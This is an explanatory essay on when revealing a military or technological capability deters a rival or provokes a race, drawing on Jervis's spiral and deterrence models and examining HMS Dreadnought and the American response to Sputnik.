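# Capability revelations that provoke a race instead of deterring the rival

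## What does it mean to reveal a capability, and how can a rival respond?

A capability revelation is an event that shows a rival what a state or company can do, whether or not anyone meant the rival to see it. Examples include a missile shown at a military parade, a spy's photograph of a missile in its shed, and a product that any competitor can buy and take apart. Military planners and political scientists study these events because they seem to have opposite effects. Some rivals drop a plan when they learn that the other side is stronger than they thought, while others become alarmed and start a crash programme.

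The expectation that strength discourages rivals rests on deterrence, which means keeping a rival from an action by convincing it that the action would fail or do it more harm than good. This requires the rival to know about the capability. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study of when the United States should show its secret weapons, quotes Ronald Reagan's science adviser George Keyworth as saying "There's no deterrence in a black program" (a secret one). *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the same problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will answer a nuclear attack by ending life on earth, but delays telling anyone. Mahnken notes that the real Soviet Union did something similar with a system called Perimetr, which it kept secret for some time.

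The opposite expectation is that a display starts a race, in which each side speeds up or expands its effort in response to the other. The usual example is the American reaction to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Historians debate whether HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, had a similar effect, and commentators now debate the same question about AI models such as R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic.

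### How a rival finds out

Some revelations are deliberate signals. The usual means, according to Mahnken, are speeches, parades, flyovers, displays at arms shows, and stories planted in the press. The Chinese military hid its new weapons for years to prevent a coordinated response, but in 2015 it paraded the DF-21D, an anti-ship ballistic missile. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear delivery vehicles in a televised address, with animations. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives three reasons for showing a secret weapon during a crisis: to substitute for direct military action, to reduce risk in a contest of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

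A state that reveals a weapon may want its rival to respond by spending more. Mahnken suggests that the United States sometimes show a weapon so that a competitor will waste money on countering it, and he would include technological dead ends and weapons that may not exist. A burst of spending by the rival can therefore mean either that the display failed or that it worked as planned.

Revelations are probably more often by-products of building or selling something than deliberate messages to a rival. When a government openly funds a bomber, its rivals can see from the start what they may have to counter, and they learn more as the aircraft moves from development to deployment. Mahnken calls this a standard programme. Companies are in much the same position, since it is hard to sell a product while hiding it.

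Leaks can also reveal a capability, as when spies steal plans, amateurs photograph test flights, or commercial satellites photograph a hangar. The owner doesn't choose when the leak happens or what it shows, and can't explain it beforehand. A rival has some reason to trust a leak more than a parade because it seems unstaged, but governments plant leaks too. The political scientist Robert Jervis describes the same problem with private messages in *War and Misperception* (1988). One historian of the Eastern crisis of the 1870s thought that the British cabinet would have stopped fearing Russia if it could have read the czar's telegrams to his ambassador. But if the czar had known that London was reading them, he could have used them to deceive.

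Revealing a secret weapon also has a disadvantage for its owner, because a rival who knows about the weapon can prepare for it. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the adversary's ability to find a countermeasure is in doubt. If they are right, the deliberate displays on record over-represent weapons that the rival could not easily neutralise, which leaves the rival to match them, bargain or give way.

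### What a rival can do about it

A rival can respond in roughly six ways, and it can combine several of them.

The rival can hold back. The US Air Force declassified a group of satellites that watch other satellites, partly to discourage attacks on American ones.

A rival can respond by copying the capability. Any successful demonstration shows that it is feasible, even if the rival never gets the blueprints. Mahnken lists preventing imitation among the main reasons for keeping a breakthrough secret.

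It can look for a countermeasure, which may be quick and cheap if the new weapon has an obvious flaw.

The rival can build more of the same weapon. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reprints a 1903 British army memo that shows the reasoning plainly. The memo considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The staff concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis points out, they never considered the case in which neither side built.

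That missing case is the fifth response, an agreement. In *Strategy and Arms Control*, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that even enemies share interests in how each of them arms. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, treats this claim as the founding assumption of arms control and recalls that it sounded odd in the 1950s, when many Americans thought the conflict with Moscow was sharpest over arms.

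Finally, the rival can attack before the gap widens. Jervis thinks that Austria and Germany went to war in 1914 largely because they believed their position was worsening, and that Japan reasoned similarly before it attacked Russia in 1904, although its army estimated only a 50 percent chance of victory.

Mahnken advises planners to think in three moves: an action, the competitor's response, and a further action that takes account of the response. Copying, countermeasures and larger stocks are only the second move. A race also needs the third, in which the side that made the display responds to the rival's new effort.

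### The security dilemma and Jervis's two models

A display that shows a rival to be weaker may still lead it to choose an expensive race. The best-known explanation starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to be safe make the other side less safe. Jervis contrasts this with home security. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but states have few ways to protect themselves without alarming others. Between the world wars, Britain wanted a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open. Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, but a fleet able to protect British trade could also cut off Japanese trade.

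Suppose the householder leaves the windows alone and instead hangs a rifle on the porch, where a neighbour he is quarrelling with about a fence can see it. The rifle may stop the neighbour if he was planning to move the fence one night, but if he was only nervous, he buys a rifle of his own. The householder sees the purchase but not the nervousness behind it, so he buys another.

Jervis compared these two stories at the level of states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, new edition 2017). In the deterrence model, the danger is that an aggressor underestimates the defender's strength or resolve, and concessions make things worse because the aggressor takes them for weakness. In the spiral model, the danger is that two sides with bridgeable differences overestimate each other's hostility, so each treats the other's defensive moves as a threat and responds in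 turn. Jervis associates the deterrence model with the Second World War and the spiral model with the First, but concedes in *War and Misperception* that neither war fits its model closely.

The lecture notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2017) describe two models that blame war on opposite mistakes. In the spiral model, a government wrongly believes that punishing the other side will improve its behaviour, and in the deterrence model it wrongly believes that appeasement will. The notes also give a psychological account of how a spiral keeps going. Leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct looks. They believe that circumstances forced it on them and assume that the other side knows this, so when the other side arms in reply, they see unprovoked malice.

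Jervis gives an example of an argument that overlooks a rival's fear. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, argued that Americans in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up their arms, because the weapons would be needed if the Soviets were aggressive and would only waste money if they were not. But a peaceful Soviet Union might have armed in response out of fear, and the harm would then have gone beyond wasted money.

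Jervis argues that people who expect a display to deter and people who expect it to provoke disagree mostly about the adversary's intentions and little about theory. The first group usually thinks the adversary is an opportunist, and the second usually thinks it is afraid. Which model a government should follow is therefore an empirical question, but a very hard one, because intentions can stay unclear even after the archives open.

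The display may offer a clue to intentions, but a weaker one than frightened governments suppose. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, objects to the idea, which he finds in Jervis, that states unable to read each other's motives tend to assume the worst. He says that without new information, their estimates should not change. Suppose a rival puts the chance that the other side is hostile at 25%. If a hostile state would certainly stage this display and a peaceful one would stage it half the time, seeing it should raise the estimate to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%. If both were equally likely to stage it, the display would provide no new information about hostility, and the estimate should stay at 25%.

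Glaser also doubts that matching alone makes anyone less safe than before the competition began. If the rival merely cancels what the other side built, both are back where they started with less money, as the British staff foresaw in 1903. Any lasting loss of safety must have another cause, such as suspicion left over from the buildup. In Glaser's summary of Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. It also depends on how much a state can lose and still be safe. Opponents of a crash programme for the American hydrogen bomb thought the country had enough margin of safety to withstand a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought one would bring near-certain catastrophe.

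Jervis built both models to explain wars, but a race can start without fear of attack. A company that copies a competitor's product, for example, may simply have learned that the product is possible and that customers will pay for it.

### Why "the rival sped up afterwards" proves little

By definition, a race requires that the display cause the rival to speed up, and this is the hard part to establish. A rival may speed up after a display for other reasons. The new programme may already have been in the budget. Both sides may be following the same engineering advance, with one getting there first. Or a domestic interest group may have wanted the money for years and used the display to argue for it. Mahnken warns that governments respond as collections of bureaucracies with their own preferences, and that their leaders watch domestic as well as foreign events.

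Jervis argues that a spiral of hostility does not prove the spiral model, because rising tension can reflect an underlying conflict without causing it. The United States and Japan traded threats throughout the 1930s, but on his reading the exchange mostly revealed that their aims in China were incompatible. Historians have had the same dispute about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted it and that Britain and France blundered into it move by move, while Geoffrey Blainey answered that mastery of North America was at stake from the beginning. Nobody can settle such a question from the sequence of moves alone, because the answer depends on what the rival would have done had it never seen the display, and evidence for that is always indirect.

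Restraint raises the same problem, since a rival that did nothing may never have intended to act. The record is also biased, because scholars, as Jervis remarks, are drawn more to conflict than to peaceful dealings, and histories tend to omit displays that nobody answered.

The side that revealed the capability is also an unreliable judge of how its rival responded. Jervis argued that actors exaggerate their influence on other governments' policies, yet fail to see when they have frightened a rival into hostility. Domsalla quotes the passages in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, a set of student notes on Jervis's 1976 book. A government may therefore be sincere but wrong both when it takes credit for a rival's caution and when it blames a rival's build-up on the rival's character.

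Five questions get closer to an answer, and they can be put to a battleship or an AI model alike:

1. What did the actor show, and to whom? A parade for foreign attachés, a product on open sale and a stolen file reach different people and reveal different amounts.
2. What did the rival believe before? A display that confirms what its intelligence services had already reported should change little, except perhaps in public.
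3. What had the rival already planned? Budgets, orders and design work from before the event are the nearest thing to a view of the world without it.
4. What did the rival change, and when? An angry speech costs nothing. A new appropriation, a cancelled project or a revised schedule is better evidence, provided that its date fits.
5. Did the actor offer any limit along with the display? Jervis wanted policies that would not fail disastrously if the guess about intentions turned out wrong, and thought that these would have to join firmness to reassurance, meaning words or actions that convince a rival that strength will not be used to exploit it. He added that neither officials nor academics had fully worked out how to do it.

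## Did HMS Dreadnought set off the Anglo-German naval race?

The dates only partly support the view that HMS Dreadnought started the Anglo-German naval race. Germany had been building a fleet with Britain in mind since 1898, and its navy minister was planning a higher rate of building a year before the British battleship completed its trials in November 1906. Britain did not build mainly against Germany until about 1908. Dreadnought made every earlier battleship look out of date. Germany adopted the new type and built faster, Britain replied, and for several years each navy measured its programme against the other's. Neither side needed the ship as a reason to begin, but it changed the kind of ship that mattered, made competing more expensive, and probably made the race harder to stop.

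### Tirpitz and the risk theory

Alfred von Tirpitz became head of Germany's Imperial Navy Office in June 1897. In the first half of the 1890s, the office had bought mostly cruisers and small coastal ships, and only one full-sized battleship. The Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900 replaced yearly purchases with a long-term schedule for building a battle fleet. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the goal was two German capital ships (battleships and the largest cruisers) for every three British ones. That ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and Tirpitz hoped to use the fleet to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world empire.

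Historians call the reasoning behind Germany's naval buildup the risk theory. A draft memo written by Tirpitz's budget department in February 1900, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Risk Fleet”*, explains it. The drafters considered merchant shipping Britain's most vulnerable point, but they ruled it out as a target because Germany lacked the cruisers and overseas bases to attack it and could never catch up. They turned instead to the British army, which was too small to protect the country if the home fleet lost a battle. They reasoned that Germany could therefore make do with a navy smaller than Britain's, as long as it was big enough that a British government would not dare to risk the home fleet against it. By their count, the 1898 law would give Germany a battle fleet one-third as strong as Britain's, and the amendment then under discussion would raise this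 to two-thirds.

The drafters argued that Britain would struggle to respond by building more ships, because it had so many to replace that merely keeping its fleet modern until 1920 would take nearly three times the tonnage of the whole German fleet under the 1898 law. They also noted that the British had notorious trouble recruiting sailors. The naval historian Matthew Seligmann writes that if Germany had 60 battleships, the Royal Navy would need at least 90 to be sure of winning, and that Tirpitz believed Britain could neither pay for 90 nor man them.

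The German fleet was itself a capability revelation meant to deter, and its building schedule was public because the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed it as law. *The German Naval Menace*, a master's thesis by Rieser (2019), quotes a January 1906 report in The Times that Germany wanted a fleet so strong that even the greatest naval power would endanger its own supremacy by going to war with it. Tirpitz had considered how Britain would respond, but his plan depended on his guess that the response would be small.

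When workers laid HMS Dreadnought's keel in October 1905, Germany was running a naval programme against Britain, but Britain had not yet responded in kind. The Royal Navy was already concerned about Germany, and Seligmann points out that its intelligence department had been assessing the German danger since the start of the century. In March 1905 Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier to challenge an Anglo-French agreement over Morocco, and the crisis that followed seemed to bring Europe close to war. Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024), in *Meeting the German Challenge*, describe an outpouring of British naval correspondence at that time that named Germany as the most obvious future opponent and France as a likely ally. But according to 1914-1918-online, other concerns drove British building policy until well after 1906, above all France, Russia, the defence of the empire and the need to save money.

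### What was new in the ship, and why Fisher built it

Earlier battleships carried a mixture of large and smaller guns because their designers expected most fighting to happen within range of the smaller ones, as The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* explains. The last British class of this kind, the Lord Nelson, had four 12-inch guns and a large secondary battery of several calibres. Dreadnought's main guns were all 12-inch, and its turbines made it faster than existing battleships. Portsmouth dockyard built it in just over a year, when a large warship normally took two.

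Dreadnought's cost is harder to establish. The Admiralty put it at £1.68 million, compared with about £1.5 million for a Lord Nelson-class battleship. William White, a former director of naval construction, thought the Admiralty's figure a gross underestimate. He reasoned that, to build the ship so fast, the Admiralty must have ordered many of the complex parts under earlier years' budgets.

Much of the design was already public. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan for a British battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and the American lieutenant Homer Poundstone proposed a ship with twelve 11-inch guns in the journal of the US Naval Institute. The finished ship added proof that turbines worked in a very large warship and that a navy was willing to stake its money on a single heavy calibre.

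Historians disagree about why Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy from 1904 to 1910, wanted HMS Dreadnought. Arthur Marder, who dominated the subject from the 1960s, held that Fisher's reforms, including the ship, were meant to contain Germany. Jon Sumida concluded from the accounts that Fisher was trying to keep British supremacy at a price the country could afford. Charles Fairbanks stressed the savings from using fewer types of gun and shell, and the need to catch French cruisers that might prey on British trade. Nicholas Lambert argued that Fisher meant to defend home waters with submarines and torpedo craft and to send squadrons of fast, heavily armed cruisers wherever the empire needed them.

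Angus Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, accepts much of this and concludes that the battleship was a stopgap. The 1905–06 budget provided for one battleship and four armoured cruisers, one of which the Admiralty later dropped. The cruisers, which were later called battlecruisers, still made up most of the programme. Fisher had written in May 1904 that traditional battleships had lost their function because fast torpedo craft and submarines could now sink them. But his own committee outvoted him on moving straight to the cruiser, and neither the navy nor the public was ready to give up battleships. Ross suggests that Fisher chose a battleship he could build quickly, in a dockyard he knew well, to show sceptics what turbines and uniform guns could do. According to the website Navy General Board, however, Fisher's policy summary of January 1907 treated cost-effectiveness as the ship's main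 advantage.

Ross thinks Dreadnought was also, to some extent, a signal. Fisher wanted faster building partly because he thought a show of British shipbuilding skill would deter others, and Ross supposes that he hoped to stun rivals into hesitating over their own programmes. This is an inference about Fisher's intentions, and if he meant to send a message, it concerned the speed of British yards and went to every naval power. He weakened it by surrounding the design with unusual secrecy, which White complained kept the British public ignorant and bred wild speculation while foreign navies learned what they needed anyway. He also could not repeat Dreadnought's building speed. The three battlecruisers from the same budget were completed only between 1908 and 1909, so a rival who took Dreadnought's building time as the British norm would have been badly misled.

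### How the ship shrank Britain's lead

Britain had a large stock of older battleships, and the new type reduced their value. Suppose, for illustration, that Britain has 40 old battleships and Germany 20. Germany would need years of extra building to change that two-to-one ratio. Now suppose only the new type can fight in the main line of battle, and each country builds three a year. Britain still has far more battleships overall, but its lead in the ships that decide a battle is only whatever head start it had in building the new type. Britain could no longer count on the lead it had built up over decades of spending.

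The example exaggerates, since old battleships did not become worthless overnight, but the British public debate soon treated them much as if they had. In the panic of 1909, politicians and newspapers compared the two navies by counting only modern battleships and battlecruisers, and treated a possible German lead in these ships as a possible loss of command of the sea.

John Brooks makes the critics' case against the ship in *Dreadnought: Blunder, or Stroke of Genius?* (2007). Britain had traditionally let others take the risk of new designs and then used its superior shipyards to overtake them. Fisher abandoned that policy and, in Brooks's view, built a ship that other powers, Germany in particular, had to answer. He argues that another improved version of the older type would have kept Britain safe and delayed the next round of building.

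Ross replies that Brooks leaves out the battlecruisers. With those on order, more slow ships with four heavy guns would have made little sense. A pause in building would also have been difficult because British yards needed regular orders to keep their plant and workers, though Ross grants that the navy's lead was large enough to allow one in theory. This is a fair defence of Fisher's reasoning, but it does not answer most of Brooks's claim about Germany. A better objection is that designers in other countries had published the idea by 1903. Someone would probably have built such a ship within a few years, and Britain would then have faced the same loss without the head start. Brooks does not deny that possibility, but his case depends on the value of the delay, which nobody can measure.

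Switching to dreadnoughts was also expensive for Germany. Many slipways that had launched the older battleships were too small for one of Dreadnought's size. The new German ships were also too big for the canal between the North Sea and the Baltic, so for years the navy could not easily move its best ships from one sea to the other. Between 1906 and 1909 the German naval budget rose more than 60 percent, from 259 million marks to 419 million, and the switch to the new type accounted for much of the increase.

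### Three ships a year, then four

The best evidence of what Germany would have done without Dreadnought is what Tirpitz planned before he had seen the ship perform. In November 1905, about a month after work on it began, he wrote a survey of his policy for the chancellor. Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024), in *Obstacles, Success, and Risks*, summarise the policy's main aim as building three large ships a year indefinitely, a rate fixed by law so that the Reichstag could not interfere through the annual budget. The fleet's chief purpose was to eliminate what he called the English threat. His next step would be to ask the Reichstag again for six large cruisers it had refused in 1900.

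The Reichstag passed the 1906 amendment, with a rate of three large ships a year, months before Dreadnought finished its trials. The British ship changed the type of ship Germany built, as the navy fitted battleships and battlecruisers of the new kind into its existing programme. The timing is not perfect evidence, because German officers read the foreign press and may have had some idea by November 1905 of what Fisher was building. But three ships a year matches Tirpitz's older ambitions so closely that Dreadnought explains little of the rate.

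The German law of 1908 raised the building rate to four ships a year for four years, an acceleration that Seligmann and Epkenhans call quite surprising given the earlier plans. The new type may well have mattered here, because it had partly reset the count of ships and so gave Germany more to gain from a burst of building. But Britain was cutting its own programme at the time. The Admiralty's standing rule was four large armoured ships a year. After the agreement with France and Japan's destruction of the Russian fleet in 1905, the Liberal government, which wanted money for old-age pensions, cut the 1906–07 programme from four ships to three, to loud protest in Parliament. In 1908 it ordered two. If the government hoped this would lead Germany to build less, it was disappointed, since Germany went up to four that year.

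Tirpitz's plan was by then in trouble at home. The German Empire's debt, which Seligmann and Epkenhans put at about 1.1 billion marks in 1890, was an estimated 3.2 billion in 1905 and 4.8 billion in 1910. The parties could not agree on a tax reform to control it. In the middle of 1908 the British government let Berlin know that it would compete unless Germany slowed its shipbuilding, and in August the kaiser flatly refused. The chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, began to ask Tirpitz whether Britain might attack the German fleet before it was strong enough to fight. Under the risk theory, Germany would be safe once the fleet was complete, but until then it could only hope for British patience.

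### The scare of 1909

Britain greatly increased its naval building in response to a leak about contracts and a mistaken estimate of German industry. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, which examines the surviving intelligence, is the fullest account.

From 1905, British naval attachés reported that German shipyards were growing. The reports caused little alarm at first, because a battleship's guns and their mountings took longer to make than its hull. But Krupp, which supplied most of the German navy's heavy guns, was also expanding its works at Essen. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Edmond Slade, concluded that Germany would soon be able to start eight or nine battleships a year and finish each in two and a half to three years. Two months earlier the Admiralty had put Britain's own maximum at six a year, each taking two years. Britain had always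 assumed that it could let a rival begin a race and then overtake it, and Slade's figures suggested that it no longer could.

Evidence then emerged that Germany was using its new capacity. On 13 October 1908 the Berliner Tageblatt reported that the navy had already assigned orders for two battleships that it was not due to assign until after 1 April 1909. The attaché in Berlin, Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and added that the yards were collecting materials. The Admiralty wanted a second source and turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who ran much of the arms firm Vickers. He travelled to Danzig early in 1909, and when the Schichau shipyard refused to let him in, he walked out on the ice in front of it. From there he saw a battleship's keel on a slip that a small cruiser had just left. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate,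 for the second half of the year. That was about as much as all the main British arms firms together used in a year.

The Admiralty had expected Germany to have completed 13 modern battleships and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912. It now feared 17, and possibly 21, against 18 for Britain. Germany had completed ten by that date.

The Admiralty's evidence was accurate but incomplete. At the end of March 1909 Tirpitz admitted in the Reichstag that he had promised two contracts early, for the battleship Oldenburg and the battlecruiser Goeben. He said he had wanted a better price and still expected the ships 36 months after the official date. Neither entered service early. German yards needed 36 to 40 months for a large ship, partly because the navy kept changing designs and partly because the combine that made nearly all its armour had no competitor and delivered late. British visitors had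 seen excellent factories but knew little about how orders were administered.

London had also received an innocent explanation from Philip Dumas, Heath's predecessor in Berlin, who recorded telling his superiors in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to keep men employed during a slump. The Admiralty suspected a worse motive, and not unreasonably. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of the published schedule, and once that proved false, there was little reason to trust him on completion dates. Fisher told the king's staff that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, argued more generally that what mattered was what the Germans could do when the need arose, whatever they said about their plans.

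The government had planned a modest programme, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, David Lloyd George, and Winston Churchill argued in cabinet against increasing it. Public campaigners for more ships used the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". After months of argument, the Admiralty's intelligence persuaded the government to settle on eight ships for the year, twice the German rate and four times Britain's own order of 1908. To help pay for the ships and for pensions, Lloyd George introduced new taxes in the People's Budget, which led to a constitutional crisis.

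### Was Britain really racing Germany?

Some historians doubt that Germany was the Admiralty's main concern when it built Dreadnought. Lambert has argued that the Admiralty was less worried about Germany than commonly supposed, and exploited public fear to get money. Sumida treats Germany as one of several major concerns. On this view, France and Russia were the greater danger because their fast armoured cruisers could attack British trade, while a German battle fleet could be confined to the North Sea. Fisher's planned navy of submarines and battlecruisers fits this view much better than a battleship race does.

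Seligmann rejects the view that the Admiralty was planning around torpedo craft and battlecruisers. After 1905, most of Russia's navy had been sunk and France was becoming a friend. Britain's old fortified harbours faced France, so the long North Sea coast was poorly defended, and much of it was closer to German ports than to the Royal Navy's. His strongest argument is that the Admiralty would not have ordered 32 modern battleships by August 1914 and set them to face Germany if it had been planning around torpedo craft and battlecruisers.

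Seligmann shows that the men who used the intelligence behind the 1909 scare believed it. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had been appointed partly for his reputation for cutting military budgets, yet he threatened to resign unless he got eight ships. The junior admirals on the board also threatened to resign, and one of them described the same fears in a private letter to a colleague, where he had nothing to gain by inventing them. Internal navy reports still treated the early German contracts as fact in 1913. Fisher's sincerity is harder to establish because he said whatever suited the moment, so Seligmann judges him by his conduct. Fisher had accepted cuts for years, but he fought them in 1909.

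The two sides are partly arguing about different years. Sumida and Lambert are persuasive on why Fisher wanted new kinds of ship in 1904 and 1905, when Germany was only one worry among several. Seligmann is more persuasive on what drove British orders from 1908 onwards. His evidence shows that the Admiralty did not make up the 1909 scare, although the threat was smaller than people thought at the time.

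Rieser instead uses the spiral model described earlier. He argues that Britain and Germany fell into such a spiral and that hostile newspapers in both countries made it worse. Many Germans already feared a surprise British attack on their fleet in harbour, like the one on the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in the Napoleonic Wars, and British readers were buying novels about a German invasion. The account in 1914-1918-online describes fleet reviews and launches as performances of power that also stoked hostility on both sides, even after the outcome of the building contest was clear.

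But the model fits the German programme badly. According to Tirpitz's papers, he was building against Britain to win concessions that it did not want to make. The British were right about the fleet's purpose, but in 1909 they overestimated how fast Germany was building it. Rieser himself accepts that the German threat was credible and blames the press for exaggerating it.

### Outbuilt

Britain's response upset the calculations behind Tirpitz's risk theory. He had expected a contest in numbers that Britain would find too expensive. As Seligmann describes it, the Royal Navy competed in numbers but also made each class bigger, faster and better armed than the last, so Germany had to pay more for every ship while falling further behind. The People's Budget showed that Britain could raise the money the navy needed. In Germany, the landowning parties blocked an inheritance tax, which contributed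 to Bülow's resignation in 1909, and each new class of ship made the shortage of money worse.

By 1909 Bülow believed that Germany could not afford both a strong army and a strong navy. His successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, sought an agreement with Britain, but the talks, which included a visit to Berlin by the British war minister, Richard Haldane, in February 1912, failed. Tirpitz used the 1911 crisis over Morocco to get one more navy law through the Reichstag in June 1912, which promised an eventual 61 capital ships. On paper this was his greatest success, but more and more critics inside and outside the government wanted money for the army, which would have to fight France and Russia if war came. The army received large increases in 1912 and 1913, and the special rate of four ships a year ended. The German navy's leaders never admitted that they had lost, and both countries went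 on building until 1914, but by about 1912 the German government as a whole no longer put the contest with Britain first.

Totals for 1914 vary with what the writer counts. The encyclopedia gives 45 ships for Britain and 26 for Germany, counting battleships and battlecruisers both in service and under construction. Seligmann's figure of 32 for Britain is the number of battleships ordered, excluding battlecruisers. Both British figures exceed the number of these ships that Britain could have sent to sea on the day war broke out. By the encyclopedia's count, Germany had about 58 percent of the British total, short of the two-thirds that Tirpitz's plan relied on.

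Britain therefore won by outbuilding Germany. Evidence that Britain could keep paying year after year seems to have discouraged Berlin, which a single impressive ship had not done. Losing the race did not make Germany's leaders more cautious. According to the encyclopedia, the naval race did not cause the war, but defeat in it added to the German elite's panic about losing its place among the world powers, and that panic was a necessary condition for the gambles they took in July 1914. The risk fleet was meant to keep Britain from going to war with Germany, but Britain did so the following month, and its distant blockade kept the German battleships idle in port for most of the war.

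## How did the United States respond to Sputnik, and was Sputnik the cause?

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, reached orbit on 4 October 1957. Within a year the United States had set up a civilian space agency and a military research agency, and had begun a large programme of federal aid for teaching science. Without Sputnik, Congress would probably have done these things later or on a smaller scale. Sputnik did not start the American missile programme, which President Dwight Eisenhower had given top priority in 1955, and he kept the defence budget nearly flat after the launch. The larger expansion came under his successor, John F. Kennedy. By then the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had spent several years boasting of rockets he did not have, and American intelligence agencies had predicted that he would soon have hundreds. The agencies corrected their estimate in September 1961,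 but the United States continued to build more missiles.

### What the launch showed

Sputnik was a metal sphere weighing 83.6 kilograms. According to NASA, it had passed over the United States twice, unnoticed, before Radio Moscow announced it. The sphere was harmless, but the rocket that carried it was of the type the Soviet Union was testing as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which American analysts called the SS-6. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead across an ocean. The launch did not show whether the Soviet Union could land a warhead accurately, how many of these rockets it had, or how many it meant to build.

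Officials in Washington already knew about the rocket. The Soviet news agency TASS had announced a successful ICBM test in August, and the United States had been watching the test range for some time. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, briefed the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, on 10 October. According to a copy of the minutes hosted by ICAAD, he said the signs before the launch had pointed to either a satellite or an ICBM. The United States also had its own satellite project, Vanguard. The main American satellite was due the following March, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's summary of the minutes of an 18 October cabinet meeting.

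The administration had not expected the public to be so worried, according to NASA's introduction to a memo by John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state and Allen's brother. Dulles wanted the press office to put the launch in proportion. Eisenhower tried to do this on 9 October, telling reporters that the satellite and the missile were "related only indirectly" (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1957). That was true of the American programmes, which used separate rockets, but not of the Soviet ones.

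In private, some officials thought the launch had helped them. The administration wanted to send reconnaissance satellites over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept that satellites may cross borders. Sputnik crossed them and nobody protested. NASA quotes the deputy secretary of defence, Donald Quarles, as saying on 8 October that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". Eisenhower then asked how the American reconnaissance satellite was coming along. Three years later, photographs from such satellites helped expose Khrushchev's bluff.

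### New agencies and an old budget

RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* gives the usual account, in which panic over a gap in space technology led to the founding of NASA. The timing fits this account. In February 1958 the Defense Department opened the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run military space projects and other advanced research. In July Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, which opened on 1 October and absorbed an aeronautics research body founded in 1915. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, rose from about $40 million to about $134 million in one year.

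Education is the clearest case of Sputnik's influence. Eisenhower met scientists on 15 October to discuss science education and the satellite, according to a list of documents in the Eisenhower Presidential Library's *Sputnik and Space Race*. Supporters of federal money for schools had been losing in Congress for years, and the House had killed a school construction bill in July 1957. After the launch they could present school funding as a matter of defence, as they did in the title of the National Defense Education Act.

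In space, Sputnik sped up a programme that already existed. Vanguard's first attempt to launch a satellite exploded on the pad in December 1957. The army had a suitable rocket but had not been allowed to use it to launch a satellite. It got permission after the Soviet launch and put up the first American satellite on 31 January 1958. Vanguard orbited a small test satellite in March, the month the cabinet had expected the main one. The Soviet launch therefore brought forward the first American satellite by weeks or months, and it also gave the president a reason to put civilian space work under one agency.

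The Gaither Report, the best-known call for a much larger effort, also began before Sputnik. The *Editorial Note* in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* dates the decision to commission it to 4 April 1957. The National Security Council wanted a study of fallout shelters and their place in civil defence. More than ninety people worked on it, led first by H. Rowan Gaither and, after he fell ill, by Robert Sprague. They reviewed existing studies and broadened the subject to American nuclear forces as a whole. They delivered the report on 7 November, four days after the Soviet Union launched a second, much heavier satellite. Its recommendations would have cost about $44 billion over five years, about half of it for fallout shelters.

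Eisenhower did not adopt the report's programme. He had the departments comment on it, and in January 1958 the Council asked for further reports on missile defence, retaliatory forces and shelters. According to minutes of the January discussion, also hosted by ICAAD, *The Washington Post* had already printed most of the recommendations. Vice President Richard Nixon saw no harm in publishing the rest, except for the timetable, which he thought dangerous to publish because of its effect on allies and other countries. The congressional Joint Committee on Defense Production (1976) ranked the report among the most influential documents in modern American strategic thinking, but it had little influence on spending in the late 1950s, and no president built shelters on anything like the scale it proposed.

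Eisenhower was also cautious about space. With his endorsement, his new science advisory committee published a report on 26 March 1958 that recommended a measured pace, according to a note published with the minutes of the National Security Council (1957). The defence budget shows the same caution. Federal spending on national defence was about $45 billion in fiscal year 1957, $49 billion in 1959 and $48 billion in 1960, and it fell as a share of the economy. Some money moved towards missiles within these totals, and in early 1958 the air force got approval to develop Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM that it could keep ready in an underground silo. But work on the older American ICBMs, Atlas and Titan, began before Sputnik, and the air force had first tried to fly an Atlas in June 1957.

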